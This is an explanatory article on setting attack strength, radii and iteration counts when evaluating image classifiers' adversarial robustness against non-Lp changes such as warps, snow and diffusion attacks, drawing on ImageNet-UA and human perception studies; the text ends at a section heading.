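# Choosing attack strength and iteration counts for robustness evaluations beyond Lp norms

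## What attack settings are and how non-Lp attacks differ

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The subject took shape around 2013, when researchers showed that accurate image classifiers would mislabel photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. To measure robustness, an evaluator runs an algorithm called an attack, which searches for an alteration to each test input that produces a wrong answer. The evaluator then reports the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. That share depends on the attack's settings, which include how large an alteration it may make and how long it may search.

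Evaluators can follow established practice for attacks that add a small amount to each pixel value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, AutoAttack, which runs a fixed sequence of four attacks, has no parameters to tune, and is used to rank models on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Evaluators who want to warp an image, shift its colours, cover it in synthetic snow or swap words in a sentence have much less guidance and must choose most settings by hand.

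### Threat models and robust accuracy

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous output. Measuring robustness also requires limits on the attacker, who could otherwise replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. A threat model sets these limits by specifying which changes the attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows about the model. Most evaluations of image classifiers grant full knowledge of the model, including its weights, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should hold up even when the adversary knows how it works. This white-box access lets the attack compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel changes.

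The most common threat model uses an Lp norm to limit how much the attacker can change an image. The change, δ, is a list with one number for each pixel value, and an Lp norm reduces that list to a single size. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and "L0" counts the nonzero entries. The images x + δ for which the norm of δ is at most ε form a ball of radius ε around the original image x. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a popular choice is an L∞ radius of 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

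True robust accuracy is then the share of test inputs for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. For a model f, inputs x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, and a permitted set S(x) around each input:

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over x′ in S(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single bad x′ is enough to cost the model that input. Nobody can check every x′, and the bracket offers no slope to follow, because it stays at 1 until the answer flips. Attacks therefore work on a loss L, a smooth measure of how wrong the model's output is, and solve a constrained maximisation for each input:

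maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard way to write the problem and showed that earlier attacks amount to different attempts to solve it.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack tests finitely many candidates for each input. If one of them fools the model, the model is not robust on that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on that candidate. If none does, either no adversarial example exists within the radius or the attack missed it, and the evaluator counts the input as robust in both cases. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true value on the same inputs, and a weaker attack makes the model look more robust.

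A missed adversarial example always makes a model look more robust than it is, and a larger test set does not correct this. The error in ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, comes from sampling the test images, can go in either direction, and shrinks as the evaluator adds more images. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues compare the expected loss under the worst permitted change with the expected loss under a particular attack. The second can never exceed the first, and they call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the available methods often required networks built for the purpose.

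A weak attack can account for all of a defence's apparent robustness. Uesato and colleagues re-attacked an ImageNet defence that removes noise from images before classifying them. Its accuracy fell from 75% in an evaluation like its inventors' to zero under the stronger attack. A CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to below 10%. But a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples stayed at about 47%. Because the size of the drop depends on the model, evaluators can't correct weak-attack results by a standard amount.

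*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, rewritten in 2023) reports a similar, more recent case. A standard attack at an L∞ radius of 4/255 left the large version of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, with 15.3% accuracy. Auto-PGD, a variant that adapts its own step size and forms part of AutoAttack, reduced that to 0.8%, and a second variant that targets specific wrong classes reduced it to 0.0%. The same three attacks left an adversarially trained ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, with 38.9%, 37.9% and 33.8% accuracy. There was already a clue that the standard attack was too weak on DINOv2, because accuracy fell only from 16.7% at a radius of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, and quadrupling the permitted change should do far more damage.

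One common cause of such gaps is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attack but the model isn't robust. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to a coarse grid before classifying, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. The gradient is then zero and gives the attack no direction, even though the adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes of this effect, which are operations that break the gradient outright, randomness that makes it unreliable, and very deep computation in which it vanishes or explodes. Of the nine ICLR 2018 defences the paper examined, seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of these completely and one partially. In several cases they used a simple method, running the defence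 unchanged on the forward pass and replacing the step that broke the gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

Masking can be unintentional, and it can be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security (2022)* treats it as a matter of degree. This fits the DINOv2 figures better than a yes-or-no label, since the standard attack succeeded there on most images and failed on the rest.

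### Projected gradient descent on an Lp ball

The standard attack in these comparisons is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ ball of radius ε and a step size α, it runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting point by adding to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss (the forward pass), then compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value (the backward pass).
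3. Add α to each pixel value whose derivative is positive and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Move any pixel value that now lies more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted value, and do the same for values outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) )

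The attack increases the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. Because step 3 uses only the sign of the derivative, every pixel value with a non-zero derivative moves by the full α. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel needs four iterations to move from its original value to the edge of the ball and eight to cross from one edge to the other. A single step of size ε from the unaltered image is the fast gradient sign method, an older and much weaker attack. For an L2 ball, the usual version scales the gradient to unit length, steps along it, and projects by shrinking δ back to length ε if it is longer.

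Mądry and colleagues also gave the main reason for trusting PGD. On the small image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few iterations, wherever in the ball the search began. They then ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from each dataset. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar loss values and no outliers. They concluded that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with far higher loss that gradient methods rarely find. This is good evidence about L∞ balls around small images, but not about the space of possible warps.

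### Attacks that do not add noise

Shifting a photograph by one pixel produces a large L2 distance from the original, yet the two pictures look the same to a person. For this reason, *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) moves pixels around instead of changing their values. The attack assigns a displacement V(i, j) to every pixel position (i, j), and the new image takes its value at (i, j) from the old image at (i, j) + V(i, j). That location usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four nearest ones, weighted by closeness. For example, a displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives three quarters of the pixel's own value plus one quarter of its right-hand neighbour's. The weights vary smoothly with V, so the attack can use gradients to adjust the warp.

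Kaufmann and colleagues write all their attacks in one general form:

x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

A is a differentiable function that alters the image. The attack parameters δ are the numbers that control it: the displacements for a warp, the brightness of individual flakes for snow. The search becomes

maximise L(f(A(x, δ)), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

(Their paper prints a minimum here, evidently by mistake.) *Joint Adversarial Training (2019)* uses the same maximisation for a warp. The only change to PGD is that it steps and projects δ instead of the pixels. The ordinary Lp attack is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ.

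These attacks still use an Lp norm, but it measures the attack's controls instead of the change to the image. The warping attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019; later rewritten by Kaufmann and colleagues) limits a raw displacement field W, then blurs W to get the displacements V that it applies to the image. Blurring averages neighbouring displacements, which largely cancel where they point in different directions, so two fields with the same radius ε can distort a picture to very different extents. Radii also can't be compared across attacks. In the 2023 version of the paper, the middle setting is 3/255 for an attack on JPEG coefficients and 15 for snow.

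Non-Lp attacks also differ in their starting point. In an Lp attack, δ = 0 gives the original image and a random start adds only faint noise, but several non-Lp attacks alter the image heavily before any optimisation begins. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 75.2% clean accuracy on images whose attack parameters they drew at random and did not optimise. Its accuracy was 74.8% under random snow but only 6.3% under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. Low accuracy under an attack like Kaleidoscope is therefore weak evidence that the optimisation worked well.

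Gradients must also pass back through the transformation A, not just the model. If A includes a rounding step or an abrupt threshold, it can ruin the gradients just as a masking defence does. Kang and colleagues found it "non-trivial" to make their snow attack fast and differentiable, and they had to borrow a technique to get gradients through JPEG compression. A non-Lp attack may therefore fail because of its own transformation, even if the model doesn't mask gradients.

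### The settings an evaluator must fix

After choosing a type of change, the evaluator defines a gradient-based attack through eight choices. The radius limits the size of the change, δ. The search method, which may be PGD, another optimiser or random sampling, looks for the worst permitted δ. Step size sets how far the search moves at each step, and iteration count sets how many steps it takes. The starting point is the initial δ, and a restart runs the search again from a different one. The last two choices are the loss and which iterate the attack keeps, which get less attention but can harm the evaluation as much as the others.

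Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose a model with eight classes gives the correct class 30% and each of the others 10% on one image. It classifies that image correctly, with a loss of 1.20. On a second image, it gives the correct class 40% and one other class 45%, so it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.92. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image, even though only the second fools the model. A margin loss is the difference between the model's raw score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class, so it changes sign exactly when the prediction switches between right and wrong. Uesato and colleagues used a margin loss for this sort of reason, adding that it is easier to optimise.

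PGD produces a new image at each iteration, and the last is not necessarily the worst for the model. If the model is wrong at iteration 30 but right again by iteration 50, an evaluator who checks only the final image will count the attack as a failure. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) report in *AttackBench* that many existing implementations still return the last image. They compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and identified five programming errors. When an attack is restarted, an input likewise counts as robust only if every run fails to fool the model.

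Iteration counts are also hard to compare across attacks. One iteration takes two queries (forward or backward passes through the model) in some attacks and many more in those that adjust their own settings during the run, so Cinà and colleagues count queries instead.

The radius differs in kind from the other seven settings because changing it changes what is being measured. A larger radius permits more images, so robust accuracies of 40% at one radius and 20% at a larger one can both be correct. Raising the iteration count from 50 to 500 doesn't change what is being measured, and it can only bring the estimate closer to the true value, provided the attack keeps its best result. An evaluator should therefore fix the radius beforehand and use it for every model, then make the search as strong as the computing budget allows, with different settings for different models if needed. Using the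 same iteration count for every model favours whichever model is hardest to search. Carlini and colleagues observe that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 iterations and forbid 1,000. However, a query limit may be part of the threat model when the attacker can only send queries to somebody else's system.

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness (2021)* attributes part of the error in measured robustness to the ball of radius ε, which contains only some of the altered inputs that should keep their label. It gives a two-class example in which a classifier is perfectly robust inside the ball but completely vulnerable in the full set of such inputs, so no search inside the ball would reveal the vulnerability.

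Some non-Lp attacks blur the distinction between settings that define which images are allowed and settings that control the search. Xiao and colleagues set no hard limit on their warp, but add to the objective a penalty, with a weight of 0.05, for displacements that differ between neighbouring pixels. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, recolour an image with one function that maps every colour to a new colour. They combine a hard limit on how far each colour may move with a penalty that keeps similar colours moving together. The weight on a penalty affects both which images the attack tends to produce and how the search behaves. Kaufmann and colleagues chose hard limits for their own attacks so that the permitted set would not depend on how an optimiser balanced a penalty against the rest of the objective, which makes their design better for comparing models.

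### ImageNet-UA

Much of the evidence on non-Lp settings comes from the ImageNet-UA benchmark. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* introduced it in 2019 and rebuilt it in a later version. "Unforeseen" means that the model's developer must not train against the attacks in the test. The 2019 version, by Kang and colleagues, uses six attacks, which are L1, Elastic (which warps the image), JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor (which lays patterned noise over the image). Each attack runs at six radii on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The score for each attack is the model's total accuracy over the six radii, divided by the total that the best adversarially trained reference models reached, times 100. The benchmark averages the six scores.

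The 2023 version has nineteen attacks, at three radii each, on the full ImageNet. Eight form the core: JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor from before, together with Wood (overlaid rings like wood grain), Glitch (shifted colour channels in horizontal bars), Kaleidoscope and Pixel (blocky pixelation). The other eleven are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. The headline score, UA2, drops the reference models and is a plain mean of robust accuracies:

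UA2 = (1/8) Σ over core attacks A of Acc(A, ε_A, f)

Acc(A, ε_A, f) is the accuracy of model f under attack A at radius ε_A, by default the middle of the three radii. A UA2 of 20 therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 2019 score of 20.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6%. The highest UA2 in the 2023 paper is 27.7%, for the large DINOv2. That model's accuracy under L∞ PGD was 15.3%, but it fell to zero under a stronger search. The 27.7% was measured with ordinary PGD, not the stronger search, and the paper suggests that future work compare against AutoAttack instead.

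## Setting the size of the permitted change

If an evaluator sets the radius too low, almost every model looks robust. If the radius is too high, the attack produces images that nobody could label, and the evaluation still counts the model's errors on them as a lack of robustness. L∞ attacks have customary radii, such as 4/255 on ImageNet, but attacks that warp an image or add snow to it do not.

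### Radii and their units

Even for Lp attacks, a radius can be misread without its pixel scale. An L∞ radius of 8 in one paper and 8/255 in another are usually the same limit, because some researchers store pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. Kang and colleagues used the 0–255 scale for the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, so their largest L2 radius of 4,800 equals 18.8 on the 0–1 scale.

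Radii under different norms aren't comparable, even when pixel values use the same scale. An ImageNet classifier typically takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 gives an L2 distance of about 3,100. An attack limited to an L2 radius of 1,200 can't make that change, but it can move 22 values from 0 to 255.

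For non-Lp attacks, the radius can change its meaning between two versions of the same benchmark. These are the radii that Kang and colleagues used in 2019 and that Kaufmann and colleagues used in 2023:

| Attack | 2019, smallest to largest | 2023, low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 to 32 (out of 255) | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
| Elastic | 0.25 to 16 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 |
| JPEG | 0.062 to 2 | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 |
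| Fog | 128 to 8,192 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Snow | 0.0625 to 8 | 10, 15, 25 |
| Gabor | 6.25 to 1,600 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 |

Only the L∞ row can be converted by dividing by 255. In 2019, the Elastic radius capped the horizontal and vertical parts of every raw displacement separately, in pixels. The 2023 settings give an L2 norm for Elastic and no unit, so a 2023 radius of 0.5 can't be read as one thirty-second of the 2019 radius of 16. Snow and Gabor changed more, because the two versions of each attack optimise different parameters. The 2019 Gabor attack adjusted properties such as the orientation and bandwidth of the noise pattern, whereas the 2023 one adjusts a sparse grid of numbers from which it builds the pattern. Readers therefore can't interpret "Gabor at radius 25" unless the evaluator names the version of the code.

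### Matching radii by their effect on trained models

Kang and colleagues needed radii that would make six very different attacks comparable. Their solution was to treat two radii as equivalent if models trained to resist each attack ended up with similar accuracy. They measured this with adversarial training accuracy (ATA), which for an attack A at radius ε is

ATA(A, ε) = max over ε′ of Acc(A, ε, M_ε′)

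Here M_ε′ is a model trained on images that A has altered at radius ε′, and Acc is its accuracy when A attacks it at radius ε. The architecture is fixed; for the 100-class subset of ImageNet, it is a ResNet-50. The training radius may differ from the test radius because training at a larger radius sometimes gives better results.

The procedure for choosing the six radii of an attack runs as follows, with Gabor as the example.

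1. Find the smallest useful radius. This is the largest ε at which a model trained against the attack still scores within 3 points of 87%, roughly what an ordinary model scores on unaltered images. For Gabor it is 6.25.
2. Find the largest useful radius. This is the smallest ε that either pushes the trained model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. For Gabor it is 3,200.
3. Double the radius repeatedly from the smallest to the largest, which gives ten values for Gabor, and compute the ATA at each.
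4. Choose the six radii whose ATA values come closest to those of the L∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, measuring closeness by the sum of the absolute differences.

There are 210 ways to pick six radii from ten. The best set for Gabor was 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600, with a gap in the middle where the extra radii would have added little. The resulting ATA values, in percent, compare with those for L∞ and Fog like this:

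| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
| Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |

Gabor matches L∞ well, with differences that total 13.5 points, but Fog's differences total 86.8. Quadrupling the Fog radius from 2,048 to 8,192 lowered ATA by less than 4 points, so no choice of radius could have made Fog as hard for a trained model as L∞ at 32. By contrast, quadrupling the JPEG radius from 0.5 to 2 lowered ATA from 72.8% to 1.1%. The published numbers depart slightly from the rule in step 2. Gabor's ATA is already 14.6% at 1,600, below the 25% cut-off, so the search should have stopped there and not at 3,200. This didn't affect the result, because the chosen set leaves out 3,200.

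With the radii fixed, the score of a model M against attack A is its Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR):

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ), with k running from 1 to 6

The denominator is 369.1 for Gabor and 449.6 for Fog. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a Gabor UAR of 4.9, so its accuracies at the six radii add up to only about 18 points. A model whose six accuracies total 180 points would score 49 on Gabor but 40 on Fog. The division thus corrects for some of the mismatch left by the choice of radii. Later users can also take the published ATA values and run six attacks without training any models of their own.

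This method has a weakness: ATA is itself a measured robust accuracy, so a poor search inflates it. If the search for bad warps is weak, trained models will look more robust to warps than they are, and the procedure will give larger radii. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) gives an idea of the possible error. Its L2-trained ResNet-50 kept 41.0% accuracy at an L2 radius of 1,200 on the same 100 classes, where the 2019 ATA is 72.6%. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but the attacks also differed. The 2020 paper used AutoAttack, while the 2019 attack tried to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all.

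ATA also depends on how well the training went. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one model against Xiao and colleagues' warping attack at its usual radius and another at double that radius. When both were tested at the usual radius, the first kept 53.9% accuracy and the second 76.1%. Kang and colleagues allowed for this by trying a range of training radii, but an evaluator who trains a single reference model per attack could easily get an ATA 20 points too low.

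The calibrated radii also don't carry over to another dataset. At an Elastic radius of 2, ATA was 78.1% on the ImageNet subset but 45.4% on CIFAR-10. Moving a pixel by a fixed distance matters more in a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide.

### Matching radii by what people notice

An alternative is to call two radii equivalent if people notice the change equally often. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw two images for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and answered whether the images were the same or different. One image was a photograph from the 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the other was an attacked copy of it, made against a model trained to resist that attack. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three radii each. They also included pairs of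 identical images, which participants called different 4.1% of the time.

The table gives the share of pairs that participants called different and each attack's success rate against a model trained on that attack. The Lp and JPEG radii are on the 0–255 scale. The PPGD and LPA attacks search within a limit on LPIPS, a perceptual distance.

| Attack | Radii | Called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
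| L∞ | 2 / 4 / 8 | 7% / 11% / 39% | 30.4% / 44.3% / 55.7% |
| L2 | 600 / 1,200 / 2,400 | 8% / 12% / 51% | 40.6% / 59.0% / 88.5% |
| JPEG | 0.0625 / 0.125 / 0.25 | 6% / 16% / 51% | 19.5% / 25.2% / 44.0% |
| Warp (StAdv) | 0.025 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 8% / 17% / 37% | 28.1% / 34.7% / 55.4% |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.12 | 14% / 42% / 75% | 14.8% / 30.8% / 71.1% |
| PPGD | 0.25 / 0.5 / 1 | 7% / 9% / 25% | 47.9% / 68.6% / 91.8% |
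| LPA | 0.25 / 0.5 / 1 | 14% / 27% / 45% | 76.5% / 98.4% / 100.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues describe radii with the same label, such as "medium", as similarly perceptible across attacks, but the match is rough. At the medium radius, participants noticed recolouring in 42% of pairs and the L∞ change in 11%. Medium recolouring was even slightly more noticeable than the L∞ attack at its largest radius. When using these radii to compare a model's resistance to the two attacks, it is better to pair the small recolouring radius, at 14%, with the medium L∞ radius.

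Matching by visibility can also give quite different radii from matching by ATA. A JPEG radius of 0.125 has almost the same ATA as an L2 radius of 300 (83.2% and 83.5%), so the 2019 procedure would pair them. In the perceptual study, the nearest match for that JPEG radius was an L2 radius of 1,200, four times as large. ATA suits a benchmark whose attacks should be about equally hard to defend against, but if the threat model assumes an attacker who wants to escape notice, visibility is the better measure to match.

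Running a perceptual study for every new attack is expensive, so Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a distance that a computer could calculate instead. They chose LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a neural network responds to two images. The calculation passes each image through the network and records the outputs of several layers. At every position in a layer, it scales the list of channel values to length one, then divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height so that large layers don't dominate. Joining all these numbers gives one long list φ(x) for each image, and the distance is

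d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The average LPIPS distance for each attack, computed with the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of participants who noticed a difference. The correlation was almost as high with a ResNet-50. Even with random network weights, LPIPS distance tracked people's answers better than L2 distance did.

The 0.94 describes averages over whole attacks, which smooth out the differences between images, so it doesn't mean that LPIPS can predict which of two particular images looks more altered. The table also shows that an LPIPS limit doesn't fix how visible an attack will be. PPGD and LPA had the same limit of 0.5 at the medium radius, yet participants noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. LPA may come closer to the limit, or it may find visible changes that have little effect on AlexNet's activations.

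### Checking that people can still name the image

Many non-Lp attacks, such as Snow, are meant to be visible, so whether people can still tell what the picture shows matters more than whether they notice the change. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this for the eight core attacks of the 2023 ImageNet-UA, at the medium radius that the headline score uses. Paid raters saw images from 200 ImageNet classes and were asked to choose the right label for each from several options or mark it as too corrupted to label. The researchers took the majority vote of four raters.

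| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |

The paper gives an average of 91.2% for attacked images, although its eight rows average 90.8%. Differences of two or three points between attacks probably mean little, because raters labeled unaltered images as corrupted more often than they did JPEG-attacked ones.

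For Glitch, however, raters failed to name about one image in five and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. The original label may no longer apply to those images, so a model's wrong answer is weak evidence of a flaw. A realistic ceiling for Glitch accuracy at this radius is therefore about 80%, not 95%. The lower ceiling hardly affects today's comparisons, because the best Glitch score in the paper's tables is 23.8% and most of the gap to human performance is real. But a model that scored 75% would look mediocre even though it had nearly matched the raters.

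Lowering the radius might not fully solve the problem. Glitch turns the image grey before it shifts any colours, and even with random, unoptimised parameters it cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 55.8%. The study also offers no assurance about the benchmark's high radius, which is twice the medium one for Elastic and Wood. An evaluator who reports scores there would need a new round of ratings. (Text attacks need a comparable check on whether a reworded sentence keeps its meaning.)

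### Testing at more than one radius

Even a well-calibrated radius measures robustness at only one attack strength, and testing a few similar radii can support the wrong conclusion. Kang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that they had trained against L2 attacks at a radius of 9,600. The model held up well against small-radius Elastic attacks, which warp the image, so an evaluator who tested only those radii would have concluded that the robustness transferred. At large Elastic radii the model's accuracy collapsed, and Kang and colleagues concluded that the robustness did not transfer.

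The same paper found that L2 training substantially raised the UAR for Elastic compared with an undefended model. The training seems to protect against mild warps but not strong ones, and a single average over six radii doesn't show where the protection ends.

Radius also affects how models rank. Scionis and colleagues ranked defences with AutoAttack, then changed the radius from the value RobustBench uses. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking under the L2 norm. On ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places under L∞. They therefore recommend plotting robust accuracy against radius. Guidelines have long advised this, but leaderboards still don't do it.

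The efficient way to draw this curve is with a minimum-distortion attack. A standard attack fixes the radius and looks for the highest loss. A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖p over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Each input xᵢ then has a distance dᵢ, the size of the smallest successful change that the attack found, and the robust accuracy at any radius follows by counting:

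ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[dᵢ > ε]

Suppose five images have distances of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 10, where 0 means the model was wrong before the attack began. Clean accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at a radius of 2 and 20% at a radius of 5. One run of the attack gives all these values, whereas a fixed-radius attack would need a separate run for each radius.

A measured curve, like a single robust accuracy, can only be too high, and a weak search can make two curves cross when the true ones don't. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests on the 100-class subset, standard PGD left an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 64.5%, 45.7% and 15.7% accuracy at L∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The large DINOv2 kept 42.3%, 39.7% and 37.7%, so it appeared less robust at the first two radii and far more robust at the third. The curves crossed because PGD was too weak against DINOv2, whose accuracy again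 fell to 0.0% at every radius under the stronger search.

Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to rank models without choosing an arbitrary radius. At each radius, they find the highest accuracy that any model in their pool reaches, and they score each model by how far its accuracy falls below that over the whole range of radii. However, a model's score depends on which other models are in the pool.

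Scionis and colleagues' method covers only Lp norms. It could extend to the attacks in ImageNet-UA by minimising the norm of the attack parameters, subject to f(A(x, δ)) ≠ y, but three difficulties arise. First, some attacks alter the image even when every parameter is zero, so their curves would start below clean accuracy. Second, the horizontal axis would be in each attack's own units, so an Elastic curve and a Snow curve couldn't share a graph unless the evaluator converted both to a common measure, such as LPIPS or the share of people who notice the change. Third, the curve needs an end point. They measure attacks up to the radius where accuracy reaches zero, but under the 2019 Fog attack the best trained models still scored 64.7% at the largest radius. Human raters would therefore still be needed to decide where the images stop being recognisable.

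### Attacks with no explicit radius

Some attacks don't limit the size of the change, or limit it only indirectly. Many of them use a generative model, a network that produces images, and search its possible outputs for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues left such attacks out of ImageNet-UA partly because they are often hard to bound.

In these attacks, other settings control the size of the change in place of a radius. DiffAttack alters an image through a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step. Its usual settings include 30 optimisation iterations, the point in the denoising process where the attack begins, and three weights that balance fooling the classifier against preserving the picture's structure. Each of these can affect how different the final image looks. Another diffusion attack, ACA, has a limit of 0.1, but the limit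 applies to the diffusion model's compressed internal representation of the image, where a small step can change the visible picture a lot.

The rule that more iterations only make an evaluation more accurate holds only when the attack has a radius. Without one, the only firm cap on the change is the step size times the number of iterations. Steps of 0.04 can cover a distance of 0.4 in ten iterations and 4 in a hundred. If the model's accuracy is lower in the longer run, the attack may have searched better or may just have changed the image more, and the evaluator can't tell which from accuracy alone. An evaluator who raises the iteration count without a radius should therefore have people check the images again at the new count.

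The best evidence on how these attacks look to people comes from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for running such studies online. The researchers tested three attacks that change colours (SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three that use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). The inventors of several of these attacks had presented them as imperceptible. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ attacks at 4/255. After tests for colour blindness, comprehension and attention, 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

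Fazlija and colleagues tested whether the average ratings of real and attacked images differed by less than 0.2 points. They set this margin in advance, based on how much the average for real images varied between random groups of 50 participants. Their test avoids the common mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the images look alike, when the study may simply have been too small to detect one.

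| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

No attack came close to the 0.2 margin. NCF fooled the model most often but was also the most obvious to people, while AdvPP was the least obvious and rarely worked. Six attacks are too few to establish a general trade-off between success and subtlety, but a high success rate from an unbounded attack shouldn't count as evidence of a subtle weakness in the model. Fazlija and colleagues ran each attack at its published settings, so their results don't show how much of the visible change came from the number of iterations.

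They suggest that the images may look worse than those in the original papers because a robust target forces an attack to make larger changes. If so, an unbounded attack could change images heavily to fool a robust model and only slightly to fool a fragile one. The two models' accuracies would then be hard to compare because they would be measured on different sets of images. A radius prevents this by setting the same limit on the changes for every model.

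SCOOTER measures whether an image looks altered, but an altered image can still have an obvious label. If the threat model allows visible changes, the naming test of Kaufmann and colleagues is more relevant. Some of these attacks might do poorly on that test too. For example, ACA often produced what was effectively a new picture, which showed the main object in abstract form and only vaguely resembled the original.

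A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, and cheaper substitutes have so far been unreliable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could rate all 2,966 test images for about $4.90. It consistently flagged the results of four attacks but gave negative ratings to only 29% of AdvPP's images. Newer models may do better. Standard image-quality metrics, combined into one ranking, put NCF first, although people found it the easiest to spot. Sample size may partly explain this, since NCF supplied about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP about 240. TOPIQ, which scores images one by one, agreed best with people, but its correlation with human ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3. An automatic score can help an evaluator discard settings that are plainly too strong before paying for human ratings, but it can't yet replace those ratings.

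## Choosing a search method for each type of change

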